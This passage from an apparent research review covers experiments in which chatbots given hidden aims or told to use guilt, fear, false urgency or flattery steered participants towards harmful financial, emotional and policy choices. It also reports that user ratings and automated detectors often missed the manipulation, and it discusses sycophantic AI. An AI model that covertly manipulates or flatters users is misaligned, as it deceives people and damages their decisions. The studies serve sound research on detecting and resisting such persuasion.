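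Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by putting real bonus money into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The table gives the share who did each, calculated from the counts in the appendix.

| Domain | Outcome | Cards | Goal-only AI | Cue-instructed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
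| | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| | Asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of flipping (the number who flipped divided by the number who didn't) were 1.87 with the cue-instructed AI and 0.54 with the cards, for an odds ratio of 3.4 (interval 2.6 to 4.5). In policy, both AIs had larger effects than the cards on every measure except donations. In health, the goal-only AI strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, and only the cue-instructed AI flipped more people than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest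 that safety training may have kept the model close to its script on health. The health cards, which were made to look like focus group reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

Telling the AI to manipulate made a significant difference on only three of the twelve outcomes, none of them in policy.

Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these tests combine the conditions, so they don't show that the AI had a larger effect in one country than in another. The tests would give the same result if people in India were more willing to sign a petition regardless of what they had just read.

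### Counting manipulative cues

A language model checked each of the AI's replies in the policy studies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to use these cues and in 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal.

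This judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, made up mostly of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time. Some of the 8.8% may therefore be false alarms.

More cues didn't consistently mean more persuasion. Conversations in which the AI maligned a group or cast doubt on the participant's sources were more likely to change beliefs, but those in which it appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to. The direction of causation is unclear, because an AI may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many pairs of cues and outcomes, so some of these correlations could be due to chance.

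### Ratings of the cue-instructed AI

Participants answered questions about AI in general and rated their agreement with eight statements about the chatbot on a five-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the chatbot ratings differed between domains, and found that people rated the AI least favourably in health. They report no such test between the two AIs, and no comparison of general attitudes to AI between conditions. However, their appendix gives the average and spread of each chatbot rating for both AIs, so the two can be compared. The table shows five of the eight ratings, with the goal-only AI first in each pair.

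| Statement | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was helpful | 4.25 / 4.24 | 3.90 / 4.06 | 2.71 / 3.16 |
| It was knowledgeable | 4.32 / 4.36 | 4.06 / 4.21 | 2.78 / 3.32 |
| I enjoyed the conversation | 4.08 / 4.09 | 3.81 / 3.97 | 2.90 / 3.21 |
| It gave a balanced and objective perspective | 3.70 / 3.50 | 3.56 / 3.47 | 2.48 / 2.64 |
| Its main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself | 3.64 / 3.50 | 3.80 / 3.82 | 2.73 / 2.99 |

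In the policy domain, participants rated the cue-instructed AI just as helpful as the other AI, but less balanced, by 0.20 points (interval 0.10 to 0.30), and less concerned with their interests, by 0.14 points (0.04 to 0.24). With eight statements in each of three domains, there were 24 comparisons, so the smaller gap could be due to chance, but the gap in ratings of balance is hard to explain by chance.

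The gap is still small, with a standardised difference of 0.16, so a single rating of each AI would rank the cue-instructed one lower only about 55% of the time. If a company averaged 100 ratings for each AI, that would rise to about 87%. But in the conspiracy experiments, averaging ratings of argument strength would make the company more confident in the wrong answer, so it seems to matter a good deal which question raters are asked.

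The health results go the other way. Participants there rated the cue-instructed AI as more helpful, by 0.45 points (interval 0.33 to 0.57), and even as slightly more balanced, by 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28). The ranking probability for helpfulness is 59% in its favour. This may be because the supplements were fictional and the goal-only AI was instructed not to invent misinformation, so it could only repeat a short description. Participants did find it more repetitive. The cue-instructed AI may have gone beyond the description. The helpfulness gap was also widest in the domain where the two AIs differed most in how many people they flipped, so participants may partly have been rating how convinced they felt.

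In policy and finance, participants misjudged both AIs, which comparing the two doesn't show. Both had secret instructions to argue for one side, yet the average participant agreed that the AI was balanced and that its main priority was helping them decide well. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised these averages a little. However, participants in the health studies were quite willing to disagree with the same statements, apparently because the AI was dull.

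### Financial and emotional decisions

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say how much harm the persuasion did. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided this problem by writing scenarios with one good option and three bad ones. Their 233 participants faced either financial choices or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. The bad options included a product that did not exist in the financial scenarios and blaming oneself in the emotional ones.

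In three scenarios, each participant rated the four options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. The neutral agent tried to benefit the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden objective, and a third agent had a hidden objective plus a set of tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial choices** | | | |
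| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional choices** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
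| Mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract gives slightly different ones for harmful financial choices, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had only a hidden objective. In both sets of figures, people made harmful choices far more often with the manipulative agents than with the neutral one.

Sabour and colleagues call the helpfulness ratings comparable across agents and conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That is a fair description of the results for emotional choices, given such small groups, but it is a little too strong for financial choices. There, the percentages imply that 39 of 40 people found the neutral agent helpful, compared with 63 of 76 for the two manipulative agents together. A gap like that would occur by chance in only about 3% of such studies. People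 did rate the manipulative agents lower, but five out of six still called them helpful, so a good rating is very weak evidence of good advice. The main results cover helpfulness but not trustworthiness.

The comments about hidden motives were more informative. In the financial scenarios, 16 of the 76 people who met a manipulative agent mentioned a hidden motive, and nobody who met the neutral agent did. Investigating every such comment would have produced no false alarms in those scenarios, but it would have missed 79% of the people who met a manipulative agent. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

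The agent with tactics led about as many people into harmful choices as the agent with only the objective, but its hidden motive may have been easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned a hidden motive when the agent had tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the objective. With 38 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

The agent's tactics were mostly pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the participant feel good, while 5.1% used guilt and 1.9% fabricated information. Fabrication was also rare in the financial scenarios, at 3.9%. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted include guilt and false urgency but not charm or flattery, so their method would have missed much of what this agent did. Participants also have trouble recognizing these tactics, because feeling good is a reason to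 call an agent helpful.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly about manipulation. Their PUPPET project recorded 1,035 people in the UK and the US as they asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. A participant might choose the question "Should I start investing?" and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then chatted with the AI for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

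Four of the six versions of the AI had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as increasing the user's dependence on the AI, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The prompts for the harmful and prosocial versions differed only in the aim. At each turn, these four versions received three randomly chosen manipulation tactics and could use one or none of them. The other two versions were neutral and gave balanced pros and cons. Half of the six versions also had personal information about the participant.

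The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the AI's aim was harmful (odds ratio 2.01). This shows that the AI could steer people in its intended direction, but not that harmful aims are more persuasive than good ones, because the prosocial AI had no reason to push anyone towards that belief.

The average change of 15.7 points counts rises and falls alike, so it is larger than the net change in belief. Shen and colleagues report a standardised change of 0.148. Multiplied by a spread of about 22 points, this implies that average belief rose or fell by only about 3 points. A smaller replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same figures.

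After the chat, participants rated whether the AI had good intentions, whether it was pushing them towards a harmful decision, and how manipulative it was. The last question included an explanation in brackets that a manipulative partner has a hidden incentive. This is the most relevant question in the studies covered so far, though the explanation might itself have made participants suspicious. Shen and colleagues don't report the answers.

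If the released dataset includes these ratings, they would be worth comparing across the harmful, prosocial and neutral AIs. The harmful and prosocial AIs had the same tactics available, so a gap between their ratings would suggest that people can sense a bad aim. If those two were rated about the same, and both worse than the neutral AI, people would seem to be reacting to the tactics, or to being steered at all.

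### Comparing instructions, cues and impressions

Researchers can judge whether an AI was manipulative by its instructions, the cues in its messages, or participants' opinions of it. Of the studies here, only the policy studies with Gemini 3 Pro have published results for all three. Because the researchers gave the two AIs different instructions, the useful comparison is how well one can distinguish them by their message cues and by participants' opinions.

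| Measure | Goal-only AI | Cue-instructed AI | Ranking probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a cue | 8.8% | 30.3% | 61% |
| Balance rating | 3.70 | 3.50 | 55% |
| Helpfulness rating | 4.25 | 4.24 | 50% |

The last column is the chance that the measure correctly picks out the cue-instructed AI. For something that is either present or absent, with ties counted as half, this is

1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2,

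where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. One randomly chosen reply from each AI therefore gives 1/2 + (0.303 − 0.088)/2, or 61%. That is already better than a participant's rating of balance after a whole conversation.

A full conversation contains at least five replies. If cues occurred independently, 84% of five-reply conversations with the cue-instructed AI would contain at least one cue, compared with 37% for the goal-only AI. The ranking probability would then be 73%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true ranking probability for five replies is probably between 61% and 73%.

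Instructions, cues and balance ratings lead to the same conclusion about an AI's overall policy, but to different conclusions about many individual cases. About 70% of the cue-instructed AI's replies contained no cue, and the goal-only AI used some cues without being told to. Some philosophers consider a hidden aim the core of manipulation. On their view both AIs were manipulative, even though more than nine in ten of the goal-only AI's replies would not count as manipulative if judged by cues alone.

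The largest disagreement is between cues and helpfulness. The cue-instructed AI used a cue in roughly one more reply out of every five, and participants found it exactly as useful. The health studies are worse still for anyone relying on impressions, because there the instructions and the ratings point in opposite directions. (The researchers didn't count cues in health.)

Participants may have missed the cues partly because the cues are hard to identify, and not only because they were caught up in the conversation. When Akbulut and colleagues gave ordinary people written definitions and asked them to label difficult replies, their labels agreed with those of experts no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts agreed with the software only slightly better, at 0.15, so perhaps nobody can label these borderline cases reliably.

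A hidden aim can be easier to recognise for someone who knows to look for it. In PUPPET, trained annotators rated how strongly the AI pursued its aim from 1 to 5, averaging 4.5 for conversations with a hidden aim and 1.4 for neutral ones. They read only a small sample (17 conversations in the test of how well they agreed with each other), and they presumably knew which aims were possible. Participants had no such guidance, and in the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, only about one in five mentioned a hidden motive.

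The AI's instructions and counts of manipulative cues don't reveal much about how far someone moved. Shen and colleagues ran several automated detectors of manipulation and deception on their conversations, and the scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change in belief. A general rating of persuasiveness did a little better, at 0.14. This test was somewhat unfair to the detectors, because it treated participants who moved away from the AI's advice the same as those who followed it. But four language models that predicted each participant's final belief from the conversation did much better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. The transcripts evidently contain information about persuasion that the detectors miss.

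It is still unknown whether participants who receive more cues from the same AI rate it lower. Akbulut and colleagues have cue labels for every reply in the policy studies and ratings from the people who read those replies, but they report only averages for each AI. Until someone matches each participant's ratings to the cues they received, the 0.20-point gap in perceived balance could have another cause. The goal-only AI was also told not to deceive anyone, and participants may have noticed its care with the facts more than its lack of appeals to guilt and fear.

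## What happens when participants are warned about the AI

In the experiments with hidden aims, few participants recognised the AI's aim, but nobody had told them to look for one. In three other experiments, researchers warned or taught participants about AI before the conversation, then measured how they rated the AI and how far it persuaded them. The AI was less persuasive in all three. It is harder to tell whether participants became better judges, because people can resist an AI by noticing its errors or by distrusting everything it says.

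### A warning about political bias

For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without fabricating evidence.

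Before the chat, one group saw a blank waiting screen, and another read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings added a photo and facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

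On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the light warning and 0.86 with the heavy one. The heavy warning reduced the AI's effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly at the start, 22% gave up the belief completely with the heavy warning, compared with 34% without it. The general notice made almost no difference.

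The heavy warning also lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive the AI's arguments were (d = −0.31), their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their views again (d = −0.20) and their trust in AI chatbots (d = −0.10). If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who got the warning would rate the AI's arguments as less persuasive about 59% of the time and report less trust about 53% of the time. If we averaged 100 persuasiveness ratings from each group, the warned group's average would be lower about 99% of the time, even though both groups had talked to the same model with the same instructions.

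Republicans and Democrats read opposite claims about ChatGPT's training data, yet both became harder to persuade. The data can't have leaned both left and right overall, so the warning must have misled at least one group. Because the AI argued for the expert consensus, participants who read a partisan warning ended up further from that consensus than those who didn't. The same suspicion might have protected them from an AI that argued for a falsehood, but the experiment didn't include one.

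*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preprint by DiGiuseppe and Robison, used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and find out how people resisted. After the heavy warning, participants wrote more and argued more but weren't clearly more dismissive, so they probably didn't simply stop paying attention. This doesn't show that they argued well, because any challenge or counterargument counted as argumentative. The preprint also found no sign that the warnings had a different effect on people who said they knew more about the topic. If the warnings had helped people find mistakes, we might expect knowledgeable participants to benefit most, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

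### Showing participants the AI's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 UK adults a more direct warning. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, 60 of the policy statements from the 2025 political experiments, and the same information prompt. All participants learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

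One group received no further information. The second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. This label was modelled on the EU rule, in force since August 2026, that chatbot users must know they are dealing with an AI. The third group saw the same label and a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to tell them. The notice quoted the instructions.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and instructions |
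|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (0–100 scale) | +12.6 | +13.1 | +6.3 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" (1–7) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Accurate claims | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The label had no detectable effect on persuasion or ratings, probably because 98% of the participants without it already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions halved the AI's effect. They also made participants feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 0–100 scale, find the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of 7) and support stronger penalties for it (by 0.35).

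The question about manipulation is the most direct one so far with published answers. Participants who saw the instructions rated the AI as more manipulative than those who saw only the label (d = 0.36, a ranking probability of 60%). So people do use such a scale when they have information about the AI's purpose, and earlier experiments may have found weak results partly because participants lacked that information. Even so, participants who read the instructions gave an average rating below the midpoint of 4. If manipulation must be covert, the instructions made the AI less manipulative by revealing its aim, but participants rated it as more manipulative.

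The conversation may have had little effect on these ratings. Someone who has just read that a chatbot must conceal its goal has a reason to call it manipulative before the conversation starts. The notice also told participants about the AI's goal, its method and the instruction to conceal the goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of opinion because they didn't want to seem easily led.

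Spotting false claims can explain only a small part of the lost persuasion. Of the 1,448 conversations with checkable claims, 1,081 contained none that the fact-checker counted as inaccurate. If the notice had worked only by helping people spot inaccurate claims, it could have affected only about a quarter of these conversations. To reduce the average effect by 6.8 points, it would have had to cut persuasion in that quarter by about 27 points, twice the AI's entire effect.

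Participants could still have had good reasons to be more sceptical. An AI told to argue for one side will probably leave out evidence for the other, so someone who knows about the instructions can reasonably give its evidence less weight without doubting any particular claim. But that wouldn't help them tell which of two one-sided AIs was making things up.

### Teaching people how language models work

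Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson about AI in general. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose between replies, and some of the examples involved persuasion or manipulation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

The 274 participants, all in the US, then talked to a GPT-4o agent in one of three scenarios. The agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones as "Featured". Participants knew they wouldn't pay anything. They rated the agent on five ethical qualities, based on the TARES test, and on its persuasiveness. The table gives the video group first in each pair.

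| Scenario | Persuaded | Ethics rating (1–7) | Persuasiveness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% / 69.2% | 5.69 / 5.47 | 5.31 / 5.38 |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% / 26.2% | 4.80 / 4.97 | 4.65 / 4.98 |
| Hotel | 60.0% / 44.7% | 4.88 / 5.57 | 4.44 / 5.23 |

Fan and colleagues found that training led to 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96), after adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI. That sounds larger than the change in the share of participants persuaded, which fell from 59% to 48%. The evidence is also fairly weak, because without the adjustments the interval for that 11-point difference runs from about −23 to +1, which includes zero.

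Trained participants were less likely to give in, but they tended to rate the agents as more persuasive (5.21 versus 4.85, p = .052). The political bias warning, by contrast, had lowered both persuasion and persuasiveness ratings. People who have learned about persuasion techniques may use "persuasive" to describe an agent's skill, whether or not the agent persuaded them. The difference could also be due to chance, since most of it came from the 92 people in the hotel scenario.

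Fan and colleagues see signs that training made people more discerning, but concede that it seems to have made them more resistant to good and bad requests alike. They point out that among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than the video group did, but less to the agent without a cause. But only 11 people in each group paid that agent, and training may also have changed who chose to pay.

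It is fairer to include everyone, counting those who refused as paying nothing. The average donation was then about $47 in the video group and $50 in the training group, while the average payment to the agent without a cause was about $20 in the video group and $11 in the training group. Donations were therefore higher with training and payments to the other agent were lower, as expected if training made people more discerning. But the difference between the two changes is only about $11, with an interval from roughly −$11 to $32, which includes zero.

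The ethics ratings point slightly the other way. The video group rated the charity agent 0.89 points above the agent without a cause, while trained participants rated it only 0.50 points above. With so few people, the difference between these gaps could easily be chance (interval about −0.2 to 1.0), but it is no evidence that training improved participants' ethical judgements.

Across both groups, participants clearly distinguished these two agents. A random participant would give the charity agent the higher ethics rating about 69% of the time, a larger separation than for most ratings in earlier experiments. But participants could see the difference in the request itself, because the other agent gave no reason for wanting their money. They would need outside knowledge to recognise an invented statistic. Fan and colleagues didn't fact-check the agents, and even their "truthfulness" item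 asked whether participants had enough information to decide.

Participants who were persuaded tended to rate the agent higher on four of the five ethical qualities. The exception was the item about whether the agent had clearly presented important information, including downsides. As in earlier experiments, participants gave these ratings after deciding, so being persuaded may have raised the ratings.

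### When changing the label changes little

Other research suggests that beliefs about the persuader matter much less. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. It was described as an AI in half of the conditions and as an "expert" in the other half. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

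Many participants believed the description. In their comments at the end, 45% of those who had talked to the "expert" wrote as if it were human, and only 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades people through facts and evidence, not because they see it as trustworthy or impartial. However, the main article doesn't report ratings of trustworthiness or impartiality, so it can't show whether the description changed them.

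The study also can't rule out an effect as large as the 28% loss from the political bias warning. The averages above imply that confidence fell by about 7.6 points overall, and 28% of that is about 2.1 points. The margin of error for the expert comparison was about 2.4 points in either direction, judging by the published interval for the other main comparison in the same analysis. That is narrow enough to rule out a halving of the effect, as in the study that revealed the AI's instructions, but not a 28% loss.

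The evidence is somewhat mixed on whether it matters that people know the persuader is an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert.

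The topic may affect how much a warning reduces the AI's persuasiveness, but it doesn't explain why some warnings work and others don't. When an AI debunks a conspiracy theory, the facts may support it so strongly that its identity hardly matters. But GPT-4.1 was also correcting misconceptions in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, and a warning still made it less persuasive.

Knowing that the sender has an interest in persuading people also doesn't seem to be enough. All of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew that a campaign for the policy had sent the chatbot, and without further disclosure it still moved them by 12.6 points. The effect fell only when they learned what the campaign had told the chatbot to do.

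What participants were told about the AI explains the pattern better. The partisan warnings and the quoted instructions gave them reason to think that the persuader was working against them, while describing it as an AI, a human expert or an imperfectly neutral system gave them little. The warnings and instructions also told participants something new, whereas nearly everyone in the study that tested the AI label already knew that they were talking to an AI. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the studies used different models, topics and populations.

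### Better judgement or more suspicion?

To find out whether a warning improves people's judgement, researchers need to test it with both an accurate and an inaccurate AI. Suppose participants rate their trust in each from 0 to 100, with or without a warning. These invented ratings show two possible results:

| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Warning that makes people more suspicious | 60 | 58 | 2 |
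| Warning that improves their judgement | 70 | 58 | 12 |

The useful quantity is the change in the gap:

gain in discernment = (A₁ − I₁) − (A₀ − I₀),

where A and I are the average ratings of the accurate and inaccurate AI, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the warning. The gain is zero for the first warning and 10 points for the second. Both warnings lower trust in the inaccurate AI by the same amount, so a study that tested only that AI couldn't tell them apart.

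Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only an AI that was mostly accurate, and DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only an AI instructed to be truthful. Warnings lowered ratings and persuasion in both studies, so they must have done something besides help people catch false claims. Warnings may lower ratings of an inaccurate AI even further, which would still help people tell accurate AIs from inaccurate ones, but neither study can show whether that happens.

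Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could look for a hint of it in their existing data by checking whether conversations with more inaccurate claims received higher manipulation ratings, and whether the notice strengthened that link. But only 83 conversations, about 28 per group, had fewer than 80% accurate claims. An estimate of how much the notice changed the rating gap between these conversations and the rest would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, which is larger than the notice's overall effect on the rating.

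A new experiment would have to randomly assign participants to an accurate or inaccurate AI, and to a warning or no warning. Both AIs should argue the same side of the same policy question, in messages of similar length with similar numbers of claims.

Such a study would need to be fairly large because random variation in all four groups affects the result. With n participants in each group, the standard error of the gain is 2/√n standard deviations. A margin of error of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in total, roughly as many as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited. The study could also test whether the warning reduces persuasion by the inaccurate AI more than by the accurate one, which matters more for protecting people than whether their ratings change.

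## Comments, transcripts and ratings from ordinary use

Participants in the experiments above answered a researcher's questions about the AI after the conversation. People also judge an AI without being asked, by arguing with it during the chat or clicking a "thumbs up" under a reply they like. Unlike a score, these judgments can reveal why someone distrusts an AI, but they are harder to compare with the AI's accuracy.

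### What people told a debunking chatbot

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo over about eight minutes. The AI tried to talk people in the treatment group out of their theory and discussed a neutral topic with the control group.

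In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7), and the effect had not faded two months later. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The expression of concern from *Science* covers this study's data, so these figures need some caution.

Brown, Wardle and Scales (2026) reanalysed the published transcripts in *"Stupid robot" or "enlightening, smart technology"?*, combining statistical models with a close reading of what participants wrote. They discuss the results in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026). Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some unconvinced participants simply said so, while others were angry. The table pairs some of their complaints with what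 a rating question would probably record.

| Complaint | In participants' words | Likely effect on a rating |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is naive | "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." | Weaker arguments, but not more lying |
| Its makers gave it a political slant | "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals" (some version of this) | More bias, without the supposed cause |
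| Arguing with a machine is pointless | "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." | Less enjoyment |

Wardle and colleagues call the first complaint negative anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine an unflattering human trait and dismissing it for that reason. One participant told the AI that it took anything written down as the truth. Someone who thinks this doesn't believe the AI is lying, so they might give it a good score on whether it "lied or made things up", even though they reject everything it told them. The questions by Jones and colleagues would capture this complaint better, because they separate a misinformed advisor from one instructed to mislead.

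These participants were suspicious of an AI that was probably right, since it was arguing against the kind of theory that is nearly always false. Their comments show that people can be very critical of an AI, but don't show that they criticise the AIs that deserve it. The quotations also come from people who resisted, and Wardle and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear how common each complaint was. A remark made during an argument may also be an attempt to win it rather than a considered opinion of the AI.

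Wardle and colleagues worry that a simple measure of persuasion misses harm to people who resist, who might come to believe the theory more strongly or to distrust all chatbots. The original results are somewhat reassuring about the first possibility. The treatment worked less well on people who distrusted AI, but even among those with minimal trust, it typically lowered belief by an estimated 10 points or so. A statistical search through many kinds of participant found no group whose belief rose on average. Some individuals' belief could still have grown stronger, and the study didn't measure whether anyone became more hostile to AI.

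The same method could help show whether people notice false claims. For the 2026 experiment in which the AI argued both sides, a researcher could mark the claims that participants disputed and check whether these were false more often than the claims they did not dispute. This would test participants' judgment of particular claims, which a rating of a whole conversation cannot do.

### AI that takes the user's side

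The 2024 chatbot often affirmed what people said and reflected it back to them, even while contradicting them. Both are techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method the researchers' prompt never mentioned. Affirmation may earn an AI better ratings regardless of what it claims. Studies of sycophantic AI, which agrees with or flatters its users too much, test this more directly.

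In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated difference between the sycophantic AI and the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

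| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
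| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For people's own conflicts, the published intervals imply ranking probabilities of about 59% for quality and 58% for trust in the AI's integrity, close to the bunking AI's lead over the debunking AI on argument strength.

It is less clear that participants preferred the worse adviser. The forum's verdict is a standard for the imagined dilemmas, but nobody established who was right in the real ones. An AI that calls every action unjustified is no more accurate than one that calls every action justified. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so part of the gap may come from people disliking being scolded. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as affirming.

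The second experiment also varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply. The text was the same, but people who thought it came from a human rated its quality 0.64 points higher and the writer's integrity 1.09 points higher. The label had no significant effect on how far the reply changed their view of the conflict, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

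Participants' comments in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that many didn't recognise the flattery. Some called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", and such remarks were about as common for the disapproving AI. People who saw the AI as more objective were also more strongly influenced by sycophancy. This is a correlation, and being convinced may have made the AI seem objective.

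In the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and viewed it as unbiased, but viewed the one that challenged them as highly biased.

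The bunking and debunking AIs, by contrast, got nearly identical bias ratings. This may be because Costello and colleagues had selected people who were unsure about their theory, so the debunking AI wasn't attacking a firm belief. When an AI challenges a view that matters more to someone, their rating of its bias may largely reflect which side they are on.

Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. Presenting facts one-sidedly changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove their enjoyment. Enjoyment ratings could therefore fail to reflect the feature that changed people's views. Making an AI less flattering might lower its ratings without making it less one-sided.

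These experiments measure the effects of an AI's validation, not of the accuracy of its claims. A sycophantic AI can be accurate when the user is right, and one-sided facts may all be true. But the experiments show that agreement alone can raise ratings of quality and trust, so those ratings are weaker evidence of whether an AI's claims are accurate.

Brief experiments may also miss drawbacks that appear later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. In these studies, sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately but changed how they approached their closest relationships. People who rate the AI right after a chat can report the support but can't yet know about the later change.

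### Thumbs up and thumbs down in ordinary use

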